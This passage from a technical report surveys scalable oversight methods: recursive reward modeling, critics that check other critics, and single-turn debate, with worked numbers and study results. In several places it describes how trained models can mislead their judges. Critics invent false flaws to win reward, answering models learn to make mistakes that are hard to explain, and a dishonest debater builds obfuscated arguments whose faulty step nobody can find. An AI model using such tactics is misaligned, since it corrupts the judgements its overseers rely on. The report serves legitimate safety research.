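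2. People judge the outputs of a second assistant, A₂, on a harder task, with help from A₁. Developers train A₂ on these judgements.
3. A₂ helps people judge a third assistant, A₃, on a harder task still, and so on.

An assistant might help by finding relevant information, summarising large amounts of data or solving a sub-problem. Leike and colleagues think it may make more sense in practice to train all the assistants at once, and the assistants may even be copies of one model.

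One of their examples is a model that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so other assistants summarise the plot, check the spelling and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, but the results can still be hard to judge, since someone has to have read the novel to know whether a plot summary is accurate. A 2021 project by Wu and colleagues dealt with this by having a model summarise short passages of a book and then summarise the summaries. Saunders and colleagues count that project as a variant of recursive reward modeling.

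The recursion works only if each assistant's task is simpler and narrower than the task it helps evaluate. For critics, the second assumption seems to guarantee this. Judging an answer should be easier than writing it, and a critic's work is mostly judging. Likewise, judging a critique should be easier than writing one. Yet the difficulty can fall at every step without reaching a level that people can manage. If it falls from 100 to 90, then to 85 and 82.5, with each drop half the size of the one before, it never goes below 80, so adding levels doesn't help a judge who can handle only 70.

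Leike and colleagues say the assumption does not hold for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions, but holds again once the user also wants an explanation. This is a reason to train critics and not just discriminators, because a person who sees only the verdict "flawed" has to redo the work to check it.

### Where critics fit

With critics as the assistants, the scheme has four stages:

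1. People judge critiques, and developers train a critic on the judgements.
2. People judge answers with the critic's help.
3. Developers train the answering model on those assisted judgements.
4. When the critiques become too hard to judge, a second critic criticises them, and people use its objections to judge the first critic.

CriticGPT's training is an example of the first stage, and the experiments in the previous section tested the second. Saunders and colleagues say their experiment helps reduce the risk of the third stage, because it checked that help improves people's labels before anyone trained a model on them. They suggest "critiquers of critiquers" as a later step. McAleese and colleagues write that their approach is only the first step of recursive reward modeling. They do not know when another step becomes appropriate, or whether critique can serve this purpose effectively.

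Saunders and colleagues also compare the human judgements that different training methods need. Ordinary RLHF needs judgements of answers, and the model learns to give answers in which people find no flaws. Two-step debate needs only judgements of critiques, and the model learns to give answers that nobody can critique in a way people accept. Two-step recursive reward modeling needs both, because people first judge critiques to train the critic and then use its critiques to judge answers. The model learns to give answers in which people find no flaws even with the critic's help.

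In the earlier complexity analogy, two-step debate and two-step recursive reward modeling reach the same class of problems. The extra judgements therefore bring no theoretical gain, but they help in practice because a person who judges the answer as well as the critique can reject the answer for a flaw the critic missed. To go a level higher, Saunders and colleagues would train an assistant to criticise critiques and ask people to judge what it writes.

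### What a critique of a critique claims

A second critic can object that the flaw a critique describes is not in the answer, that the flaw is real but unimportant, or that the critique gives the wrong reason for it. It can also object that the critique leaves out a worse flaw, but that is another critique of the answer, and the judge has to examine the answer to check it.

One comment on the encryption program warned of an outdated library with the same name. A second critic could give the reply explained earlier, that the old library's last stable version does not offer this encryption method. The rater can check this in the documentation. Without the reply, they would have had to think of checking it themselves.

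The next level of critique is not always easier to judge, however. One critique from an earlier section objected that an article never says a Navy ship was moving people away from hotspots. If the objection is false, a second critic can quote the sentence that refutes it, which the rater can check quickly. But if it is true, there is no such sentence to quote, and the rater learns only that the second critic didn't find one.

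The reverse is true of crashes, as an earlier section explained. One failing input proves a true claim that a program crashes, but a second critic who correctly denies the crash has no single input that proves it. So a level is easy to judge when the party that is right can point to definite evidence, and adding levels does not ensure that it can. On the climate change question that Saunders and colleagues raise, neither party might ever have such evidence.

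### Whether a second critic pays for itself

Training a second critic on human approval gives it the same incentive as the first. It earns reward for every objection that people accept, including objections to valid critiques. In the invented example from the section on what "easier" means, where the judge accepted 90% of valid critiques and 60% of false ones, adding a critic lowered the share of correct verdicts on answers from 75% to 71%.

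Suppose a second critic cuts the judge's acceptance of false flaws from 60% to 30%, but also cuts acceptance of valid critiques from 90% to 80%. Out of 100 answers, the judge now correctly rejects 32 flawed ones instead of 36, and correctly approves 42.5 good ones instead of 35. Accuracy rises from 71% to 74.5%, which is still slightly below the 75% the judge reaches with no critic.

In the notation of that section, the second critic raises accuracy if

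(1 − q) × raised × (fall in "believed") > q × found × (fall in "accepted")

Here the left side is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075 and the right side is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04, so the second critic raises accuracy by 3.5 points. If 80% of the answers were flawed, the left side would be 0.03 and the right side 0.064, and the same critic would lower accuracy by 3.4 points. A second critic therefore helps most when most answers are sound, because false flaws do their harm on sound answers.

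It also cannot make up for what the first critic misses. In the example, the first critic finds nothing in 10 of the 50 flawed answers, so even someone who judges every critique correctly would reach only 90%.

This suggests a way to answer the question that McAleese and colleagues leave open. Developers could take answers with planted flaws and answers known to be correct, have people judge critiques of both, with and without help from a second critic, and put the measured rates into the inequality.

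### An experiment with people at every level

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether criticising critiques is easier than criticising answers. (This is a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied misleading answers.) Wen and Lou's team recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees, most of them full-time data annotators, and gave them five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations.

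At the first level, people answered a question and explained their reasoning. At the second, someone read two such answers, criticised them and gave their own answer. At the third, someone read the same two answers and two critiques of them, then gave their own answer. The nominal limit was 20 minutes per question. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy, the average number of minutes and the average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5.

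| Questions | Answering alone | Judging two answers | Judging two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1%, 18.4, 3.1 | 58.1%, 17.0, 3.3 | 60.9%, 15.8, 3.5 |
| Mathematics | 66.3%, 14.6, 3.2 | 82.5%, 14.6, 3.9 | 90.6%, 15.5, 4.0 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6%, 17.8, 3.8 | 78.7%, 13.9, 4.0 | 84.4%, 10.3, 4.1 |
| Patterns in figures | 65.0%, 16.7, 3.9 | 75.0%, 16.0, 4.2 | 79.7%, 15.0, 4.3 |
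| Civil service test | 69.7%, 16.3, 3.8 | 84.4%, 15.5, 4.0 | 85.9%, 12.6, 4.0 |

Accuracy rose at each level in all five sets. For English and mathematics, the researchers added another level where people judged two critiques of critiques. Accuracy reached 67.2% in English (14.2 minutes, confidence 3.8) and 93.8% in mathematics (14.1 minutes, confidence 4.0).

The times leave out the work done at lower levels. Counting the two answers, the two critiques and the verdict based on them, a single English question took five people about 87 minutes in total, compared with 18 minutes for one person working alone.

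### Whether the judges were judging critiques

People who come later in such a chain have an advantage because several others have already answered the question. Wen and colleagues tried to rule this out with two comparisons. The first used the most popular answer from earlier levels. People who judged two critiques beat this vote by 3 to 9 points. But the vote is easy to beat, because it gives a beginner's answer as much weight as the answer of someone who has compared two attempts. For people judging two answers, the comparison is useless, because a vote between two answers with ties broken at random is exactly as accurate as one answer.

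The second comparison is fairer because both methods use the same number of people. One person judging two critiques needs the work of five people. The same five could instead write two answers and three separate critiques, and take a vote among the three. Averaged over the five sets, the vote is right 78.8% of the time and the person judging critiques 80.3%. There was no difference in Chinese reading, and a difference of 0.2 points in English. With only 320 judgements of critiques, the standard error of the 80.3% alone is about 2 points, which is larger than the overall difference of about 1.5 points.

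An even simpler strategy would explain the result. Suppose the person at the third level accepts the critics' answer whenever the two agree, and otherwise ignores them and solves the question alone. If each critic is right with probability p, the critics err independently, and a person working alone is right with probability s, the accuracy is

p² + 2p(1 − p)s

With the figures in the table, this formula gives an average of 80.2% over the five sets, almost exactly what Wen and colleagues observed. The strategy doesn't require judging any critiques. The formula overestimates how well the strategy would do, because both critics had read the same two answers and would share some errors, and because the questions on which they disagreed were probably harder than average. The judges may therefore have gained something from reading the critiques, but the experiment gives little evidence that they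 gained much.

The extra reading may also be a cause. People at the third level read four worked attempts at the question, and four independent answers might have helped them as much as two answers and two critiques. Counting votes does not test this, because nobody reads anything before the count. A better control would have given one person four independent answers to read.

Someone who trains a critic on human judgements also needs to know how often people recognise a valid critique and how often they believe a false one. The experiment didn't measure either rate. Wen and colleagues scored people on the examination question, which a person could get right even after rejecting a valid critique.

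### People judging models, and models judging themselves

The same annotators then judged the work of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, on harder questions in mathematics and English. Each model wrote the answers, critiques and critiques of critiques, and the annotators judged only its latest output. The table averages the results across the four combinations of model and subject.

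| What people judged | People's accuracy | Accuracy of what they judged | Minutes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (they answered alone) | 39.1% | – | 22.8 | 2.7 |
| Answers | 62.1% | 56.8% | 20.6 | 3.4 |
| Critiques | 64.5% | 59.2% | 19.7 | 3.6 |
| Critiques of critiques | 64.1% | 61.9% | 18.2 | 3.5 |

People who could answer only 39% of the questions beat the model by about 5 points when they judged its answers. This is encouraging for human oversight, but nearly all of their improvement came at that first level. Judging critiques added about 2 points, a difference small enough to be noise, and judging critiques of critiques added nothing. In three of the four combinations, accuracy fell at the last step. People did slightly worse than the model's previous output in two of the twelve comparisons, although Wen and colleagues write that they consistently beat it.

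The choice of questions also favoured the method. The researchers removed questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, leaving only those on which its attempts differed. The judge can tell from such differences that something is wrong, but has no such clue when a model makes the same mistake every time.

In the last part of the study, models did all the judging. Critiques at any level seldom did better than the models' first answers. Accuracy varied with whether the two texts under review were right or wrong. When both were right, Qwen2.5-14B was right at least 97% of the time. When one was right and one wrong, it chose correctly in 52% to 56% of cases, little better than chance. When both were wrong, it found the right answer less than 2% of the time at every level. A smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, found the right answer in 13.6% of cases when judging two wrong answers, but in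 only 2.7% when judging two wrong critiques of critiques.

These models mostly followed whatever the two texts agreed on. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, and people may behave differently. Breaking down the human judges' results in the same way would show whether they did.

### A second model that checks proofs

Shao and colleagues offer the most complete working example of a critic for a critic. Their DeepSeekMath-V2 includes a critic of mathematical proofs and a second model that marks the critic's analyses. The second model checks whether the flaws the critic names exist and whether they justify the mark the critic gave the proof. It is also a critic, because it writes down the faults it finds in the analysis before giving its own mark.

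The human labels were experts' scores for proofs and for the critic's analyses of them. To get the proofs, the researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write solutions, and gave the experts a random sample of these solutions. Later, a single model learned both to criticise proofs and to check criticisms of them.

The researchers found that checking a reported flaw was easier than finding one from scratch, and that models needed fewer examples to learn it. This let them replace the experts in the last two rounds of training. For each new proof:

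1. The critic writes several independent analyses.
2. The second model assesses each analysis that reports a flaw, several times over. The analysis counts only if most of the assessments confirm it.
3. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest mark, the proof gets that mark. If no reported flaw survives, it gets full marks. In the remaining cases, experts mark the proof or the researchers discard it.

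The method needs both repeated analysis, which reduces missed flaws, and the second model, which reduces false ones. Suppose one analysis of a flawed proof finds the flaw 20% of the time. Sixteen independent analyses would all miss it only 3% of the time, because 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 0.03. But if one analysis of a sound proof invents a flaw 10% of the time, at least one of sixteen will do so 81% of the time, so most sound proofs would look suspect without the second model.

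Suppose the second model assesses each reported flaw five times, and each assessment has a 20% chance of wrongly confirming a false one. A majority of the five will then confirm a false flaw about 6% of the time, and the share of sound proofs with a surviving false flaw drops from 81% to 9%. Both calculations assume that errors are independent. If the critic and the second model share a misconception about a theorem, more samples will repeat it.

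*AdvancedMathBench* describes a simpler rule that accepts a proof only if the critic accepts it in all eight separate passes. The rule catches errors that a single pass would miss, but with the same 10% rate of invented flaws, it would reject 57% of sound proofs. It can work only with a critic that rarely invents flaws, which is presumably one reason the researchers trained their critic against errors that experts had marked.

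For each competition problem, DeepSeekMath-V2 kept a pool of proofs, wrote 64 analyses of each proof, and stopped when a proof passed all 64 or after sixteen rounds of revision. Experts who marked the best proofs judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. For the problems it fully solved, the proofs had passed all 64 analyses, so the critic and the experts agreed on those proofs.

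Adding the second model's marks to the reward raised the average quality of the critic's analyses, but only as measured by the second model itself. The competition results come from the complete system, so we cannot tell from them how much the second model contributed. Mathematics also suits the method unusually well, because a false step in a proof is false regardless of opinion, and an expert can usually say why. A second model or an expert would find it much harder to give a 0 or 1 to the objection that a research plan rests on a doubtful assumption.

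### What ends the chain

Every such method ends either with a judge that nobody checks or with a fact that can be established without a judge. DeepSeekMath-V2 relied on experts' marks as the final check until the automated rounds, when it used agreement among the models and some quality checks instead. Shao and colleagues say these matched expert judgements well. Jin and colleagues finish by checking whether the revised answer is correct.

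*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) includes two further ways to score a critique. One is to compare the critic's points with critiques that people wrote, and to score the overlap by combining precision and recall. The other is to have a language model, used as a "meta-judge", score the critique's accuracy from 0 to 1. The first method keeps human judgement as the final standard, but it penalises the critic for pointing out a real flaw that the human writers missed. The meta-judge could reward the critic for finding that flaw, but developers would then have to rely on the meta-judge's assessment that the flaw is real.

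In the original proposal, the chain ends with people, who do a smaller share of the evaluation as levels are added and leave more of the details to assistants they have come to trust. Leike and colleagues compare this to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people directly below. Such a company can solve problems beyond any one person, they write, if every employee is very competent. Critics do not yet meet that condition, given how often McAleese and colleagues found that they report flaws that do not exist.

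### Whether errors accumulate

Leike and colleagues leave open whether the mistakes of one assistant lead to larger mistakes in the next. A simple model makes the question more precise. Let e be the percentage of wrong judgements at some level. Suppose each level inherits λ wrong judgements for every one at the level below, and adds m percentage points of its own:

e (this level) = λ × e (level below) + m

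The table starts with 4% errors and adds 4 points at each level.

| λ | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 6% | 7% | 7.5% |
| 1 | 4% | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 10% | 19% | 32.5% |

If people and assistants correct half of the errors they inherit, the total never exceeds 8%, however many levels there are. If they pass errors on unchanged, the total grows steadily. It grows faster if training amplifies errors, as it can when a model learns to exploit a mistake its judges make repeatedly.

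Leike and colleagues hope for the first case. They say that if developers could bound the accumulation, one could argue for the whole hierarchy step by step, as in a mathematical proof by induction. They suggest combining assistants in ensembles and training them to look for mistakes. Both remedies depend on the assistants making different mistakes, which is doubtful if they are copies of one model. For Qwen2.5-14B, λ was close to 1 for any mistake that both of its sources had made.

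Omissions also accumulate. Leike and colleagues warn that if people divide an evaluation into parts and forget one, the new model may do anything in that respect. They propose that one assistant suggest how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the suggestion leaves out. The second assistant is a critic, and pointing out omissions is the hardest kind of critique to produce and the hardest for people to check.

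Researchers could measure λ directly by planting a false flaw in a critique and counting how often judges still believe it after each further level of criticism. They would have to repeat the measurement during training. Leike and colleagues cite experiments in which models learned to exploit a reward model that no longer received human feedback. In a hierarchy of critics, each level has its own reward model, so people would have to keep judging at every level until training ends.

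## Single-turn debate: letting the critique decide the verdict

Instead of adding further levels of critics, developers can make the critic the answering model's opponent. Irving and colleagues proposed a contest of this kind in 2018 and called it debate. In its simplest version:

1. Two models see a question, and each states an answer. They may give the same one.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
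3. A judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. One model's win is the other's loss, and each learns to make its own win as likely as possible.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether this is true in a given setting.

"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob says an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge would choose Bali if the exchange stopped after two statements, Alaska after three, and Bali again after four. More statements therefore don't steadily improve the verdict. The exchange should end when one side has nothing left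 to say that it expects to change the judge's mind.

Each side picks its strongest point, so the debate follows a single line of argument and the judge never hears a full comparison of the two places. A model that switches to Hawaii halfway through loses. Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits shows why it matters to hold players to their first answer. The judge, a small network, recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When two players took turns choosing the pixels, the player arguing for the true digit won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% if the liar could change the lie during the game.

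### From a debate to a single critique

The shortest debate about an answer has one critique and no reply. Saunders and colleagues describe a procedure in which a model answers a question, a model criticises the answer, and a person judges the answer good if and only if the critique is not helpful. Unlike in recursive reward modeling, the person gives no separate verdict on the answer.

Saunders and colleagues call this procedure two-step debate, counting the answer as a step. This report calls it single-turn debate because only the critic takes a turn after the answer. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, use the same name for a different procedure, in which two rival answers each get one supporting argument and neither argument responds to the other.

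### What each side earns

A critic trained on comparisons, like CriticGPT, earns reward by writing critiques that people prefer to other critiques of the same answer. It can earn reward even when the answer is flawless, because people always choose one of the critiques. In single-turn debate, the critic earns reward only if the judge accepts the critique as a reason to reject the answer, and the answering model earns reward otherwise.

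This example uses the file-opening program from the first section, which accepts neighbouring directories and follows symbolic links, and a corrected version with no flaws. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Program | Critique | Score in comparison training | Chance of defeating the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | It accepts a neighbouring directory (true) | 2.0 | 90% |
| Flawed | It accepts a neighbouring directory and follows links (true) | 2.5 | 90% |
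| Flawed | It opens files only for reading (trivial) | 0.5 | 5% |
| Corrected | It opens files only for reading (trivial) | 1.0 | 5% |
| Corrected | It is insecure on some operating systems (false) | 0.5 | 40% |

On the flawed program, both rules reward the critic for pointing out a real flaw. Comparison training also rewards it for adding the other flaw, but debate does not, because one serious flaw is enough to defeat the answer. Debate is therefore a poor way to train a critic for a programmer who wants a full list of things to fix.

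On the corrected program, comparison training favours the nitpick, while debate favours the false warning. A nitpick almost never defeats an answer, so debate gives the critic little incentive to write one, but more incentive to invent a serious flaw. Admitting that the program is sound would guarantee a loss, so even a 1% chance of fooling the judge is better. If the judge rejected every false flaw, the critic would get no reward for anything it wrote about flawless answers, and would learn nothing from them.

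The advantage of debate is its effect on the answering model. In the example, the flawed program survives 10% of the time and the corrected one 60%, so the model learns to write the corrected version. This works even if the judge makes many mistakes, as long as the best attack on a flawed answer succeeds more often than the best attack on a sound one.

This condition can fail. In an invented example from an earlier section, judges accepted a real flaw spread over two distant functions 25% of the time, but believed a false warning about an unfamiliar library 60% of the time. If these are the critic's best attacks on a flawed program and a sound one, the flawed program passes 75% of the time and the sound one passes 40% of the time. Training then teaches the answering model to avoid unfamiliar libraries and to make mistakes that are hard to explain.

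### A test without any training

Saunders and colleagues tested whether single-turn debate would provide a good training signal before training any model on it. They used their pairs of summaries, one written honestly and one written to mislead, and compared two ways of picking the honest summary:

- The model predicted directly how likely each summary was to contain a flaw.
- The model wrote several critiques of each summary and predicted how helpful a person would find each one. The highest prediction counted as the case against that summary.

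The critique-based method stands in for a debate in which the critic has searched for its best attack. It improved with more critiques, but never did as well as direct prediction and seemed to be levelling off below it. Saunders and colleagues conclude that naive two-step debate would probably work less well than ordinary RLHF for this task.

A simple model suggests why sampling more critiques has limited value. Suppose each critique of a misleading summary has a 30% chance of looking helpful, and each critique of an honest one has a 5% chance. If exactly one summary has a helpful-looking critique against it, the other wins, and otherwise the choice is random. With N critiques of each summary,

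accuracy = 1/2 + (0.95ᴺ − 0.7ᴺ) / 2

This gives 62.5% accuracy with one critique, 80.3% with eight and 71.8% with sixteen. Beyond a certain point, more critiques mostly give the model more chances to produce a convincing criticism of the honest summary. Saunders and colleagues saw accuracy level off rather than fall, but the same effect may have contributed.

They give several reasons not to dismiss debate on this evidence. The helpfulness score may have favoured nitpicks over severe flaws, so a model that predicts severity might do better, and so might larger models. The summaries were also fairly easy to judge. If labellers' mistakes about summaries are mostly occasional carelessness, a direct detector can average them out given enough data. Debate should be more useful where people are misled systematically, because judgements of critiques may be less biased than judgements of answers.

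The method chose without a person reading the critiques, so inaccurate predictions of helpfulness could explain the failure. Saunders and colleagues think this may make debate harder to get started than recursive reward modeling. A person who reads several critiques can ignore the bad ones, whereas training by debate needs a reliable model of which critiques are helpful.

### One argument for each of two answers

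Parrish and colleagues showed arguments to human judges. They hired 14 writers to read long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and argue for one of two answers to a question about the passage. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations. The writers received a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, whether or not it was correct.

The judges were 194 crowd workers who had 90 seconds per question, too little time to read the passage. They worked under three conditions in turn: the passage alone, the passage with the quotations, and the passage with both the quotations and the arguments. Three workers judged each question.

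Workers were most accurate with the passage and quotations, and least accurate with the passage alone. Adding the arguments gave no clear benefit. Workers who said in a survey after the experiment that they had read the quotations were more accurate than those who said they had not, but saying they had read the arguments made no significant difference. Jain and colleagues similarly found that evidence helped their raters more than an assistant's reasoning did.

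Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit made the task artificial, although varying it between 60 and 120 seconds in a pilot hardly changed the results. They suspect that the arguments failed partly because the writers worked independently, which left judges with two plausible cases and no explanation of what was wrong with either.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) then tested this explanation in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by adding a round of counter-arguments. People still performed about the same with arguments as without them, so the lack of a response was probably not the only problem.

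Neither experiment closely tests single-turn debate in the sense used here. A critic of a fixed answer claims a specific flaw that the judge can look for, while an argument for a rival answer may never mention one. But the results count against the idea that people will generally recognise the truth once they have heard both sides.

### What a reply can settle

A reply is most useful when the critic has made a mistake that the judge would otherwise have to find alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* includes a debate about a program that passed all ten of its tests. The critic traced the program on a sample input and claimed that it would print −1 instead of 3, but the trace left out a line that lowers a counter at the end of each pass through the loop.

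The answering model replied by pointing to the line missing from the critic's account. A judge who includes that line finds that the counter falls far enough for the program to print 3. Without the reply, the judge would have had to compare the critic's account with the program line by line, not knowing whether the account contained a mistake. The reply therefore helps the judge find mistakes in the critique, just as a good critique helps the judge find mistakes in an answer.

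In this debate the critic repeated its faulty account, so a judge who only compared the two sides' confidence would have gained nothing. In another debate, about a visual puzzle, the critic misread a 6 in the answer as a 7 and objected that 7 was not a permitted colour. The answering model quoted the row again, but the critic stood by its reading. A judge could easily settle either dispute by checking the critic's claims.

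If models train on such exchanges, allowing a reply may also discourage critics from inventing flaws, because a critic wins less often when the answering model can expose the invention. But the answering model can also use its reply to talk the judge out of a real flaw. As with the second critic in the previous section, a reply helps only if it reduces the judge's belief in false flaws enough to outweigh any loss of belief in real ones.

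### Mistakes that nobody can locate

Longer debates work by narrowing a dispute. Irving and colleagues imagine a model that claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. The model states the count for each half of the range, and its opponent says which count is wrong. The debaters repeat this with the disputed half until only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range of about a million numbers takes 20 halvings.

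The opponent has to know which half is wrong each time. Suppose it knows that the total is wrong but cannot count the primes in any part of the range. If there is a single error, the opponent has to guess the correct half 20 times in a row, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of success. After one wrong guess, it is attacking a true statement and will lose.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described this difficulty in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (December 2020). A dishonest model can build a long argument for a false conclusion in which neither side can find the faulty step. The honest side may be sure there is a mistake, but letting it win by saying so would not work, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument.

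Single-turn debate has the same weakness. If judges accept the critique that a 300-step proof contains a mistake somewhere, critics can defeat every long proof. If judges reject it, flawed proofs survive whenever the critic cannot find the faulty step, which rewards the answering model for writing long, intricate proofs. Judges could refuse any answer that the answering model cannot break into checkable parts, but they would then reject some correct answers.

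Theorists have tried to design debates that favour the honest side. The original theory assumed that an honest model could simulate another AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) replaces this assumption with rules under which the honest side can always succeed in a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. The rules also cover systems that behave randomly. This makes honesty practical when the honest side has a procedure of manageable length to follow, but the opponent in the prime-counting example has no such procedure.

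The same three researchers addressed obfuscation more directly in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One side divides its claim into parts, and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true and no longer has to identify the false one. Their guarantee holds only if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in these estimates. That may be reasonable for some arguments, but a long proof can fail because of a single step. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how developers might argue that debate training has made a system honest, also relies on assumptions about obfuscated arguments.

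### Stronger critics and weaker judges

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* later tested how much a single critique helps a language model judge a stronger one. The stronger model answers a question, a critic based on the same model assesses the answer, and the weaker model decides whether it is correct. The tasks were 976 competition programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new grid.

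The critic says whether it agrees with the answer and why. The researchers did not train it, but gave it instructions that describe a collaborative review in which both sides can win, so it has nothing to gain by attacking a sound answer. In the single-turn debate of Saunders and colleagues, by contrast, the critic has to find fault.

The judge saw the question and one of four things:

- the answer alone;
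- the answer and two speeches by the answering model in its defence, which the researchers call consultancy;
- the answer and the critic's opening assessment;
- a full debate, with two rounds of speeches from both sides.

Accuracy here is an F1 score averaged over correct and incorrect answers, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything. The table gives the gains in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

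| Stronger model / judge | Task | Critic's opening, compared with the answer alone | Full debate, compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +18.5 (14.6 to 22.5) | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +17.7 (7.4 to 27.9) | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +14.0 (3.6 to 24.0) | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | −1.6 (−3.9 to 0.8) | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
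| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | +2.3 (−1.0 to 5.7) | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

More text from the answering model's side did not adequately replace a critic. On the programming problems, using two independent consultants, each defending its own answer, made no significant difference for the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points.

The gains also depend on how well the judge does alone. The Qwen3.5-35B judge did better on its own with simpler instructions, and the benefit of the critic's opening fell from 18.5 to 10.1 points. With the original instructions and a judge as large as the critic, the benefit was 4.6 points.

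### How the critic helped

For the three judges that improved, full debate mainly reduced false approvals, measured as a percentage of all answers, compared with consultancy. The effect of a single assessment varied more.

| Judge | Wrongly approved: answer alone → with critic's opening | Wrongly rejected: answer alone → with critic's opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0 → 7.9 | 4.7 → 3.4 |
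| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 → 9.2 | 10.8 → 0.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 16.0 → 19.2 | 21.0 → 0.8 |

The Gemini and Opus judges could solve only 12.5% and 28.8% of the puzzles themselves, and had been rejecting many correct answers, presumably because they could not confirm them. The critic's agreement ended nearly all of these rejections. A critic that had to attack every answer could not have helped this way, so these gains may not carry over to the strict form of single-turn debate.

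The researchers found that successful pairings met two conditions that the others did not. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. In one programming problem, a program rejected a requested total only if the total was smaller than n, the number of points in a tree. The critic objected that the smallest possible total was 2n − 1. The judge tried n = 3 with a requested total of 3, found that the smallest possible total was 5, and correctly concluded that the program was wrong.

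The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Another language model rated how often judges checked, and no human verified its ratings, so only large differences like this one deserve much weight. In one debate, the critic rightly warned that a program failed when n was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special case for zero, and approved the program.

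The two conditions are only a plausible hypothesis, because they rest on five pairings. In the three successful pairings, the judge's accuracy with a critic was within three points of the critic's own, so a developer who wanted accurate labels could have used the critic's verdict without running the judge. The judge would matter more if the critic had been trained to win and might try to mislead it, but the researchers did not test this.

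The same researchers got a worse result in an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks. Judges approved wrong programs 90% of the time after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers attribute this to ambiguous instructions and faulty tests, and their later review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may have been correct verdicts, since these measurements depend heavily on the answer key.

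### One critique or a longer exchange

The 2026 results support using a single critique instead of a full debate. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with the full debate as with only the critic's opening in 94% to 99% of cases, and the scores did not differ significantly. For the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, the later speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection, but did not make the judge more accurate. With the Opus models, a puzzle cost about $0.76 when the debate stopped after the critic's opening and about $1.55 when it ran in full.

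These critics had no training in persuasion, so the experiment could not show whether the prospect of a reply keeps a trained critic honest. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) offers some evidence about trained models. On questions the researchers classed as hard, judges were right 65.7% of the time after a debate and 56.7% after hearing one model defend an assigned answer. Judges were as accurate with a model trained for one-turn debates as they were with two-turn debates. But the two sides argued for rival answers, as in Parrish and colleagues' experiments, so the study did not test a critic attacking a fixed answer.

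The training run by Kenton and colleagues, described in the section on whether critics improve people's judgements, is closer to single-turn debate, and a single critique was enough to improve the trained model. A reply might have exposed some of the long critiques that persuaded the judge in preliminary runs, but the researchers used a word limit, which took far fewer resources.
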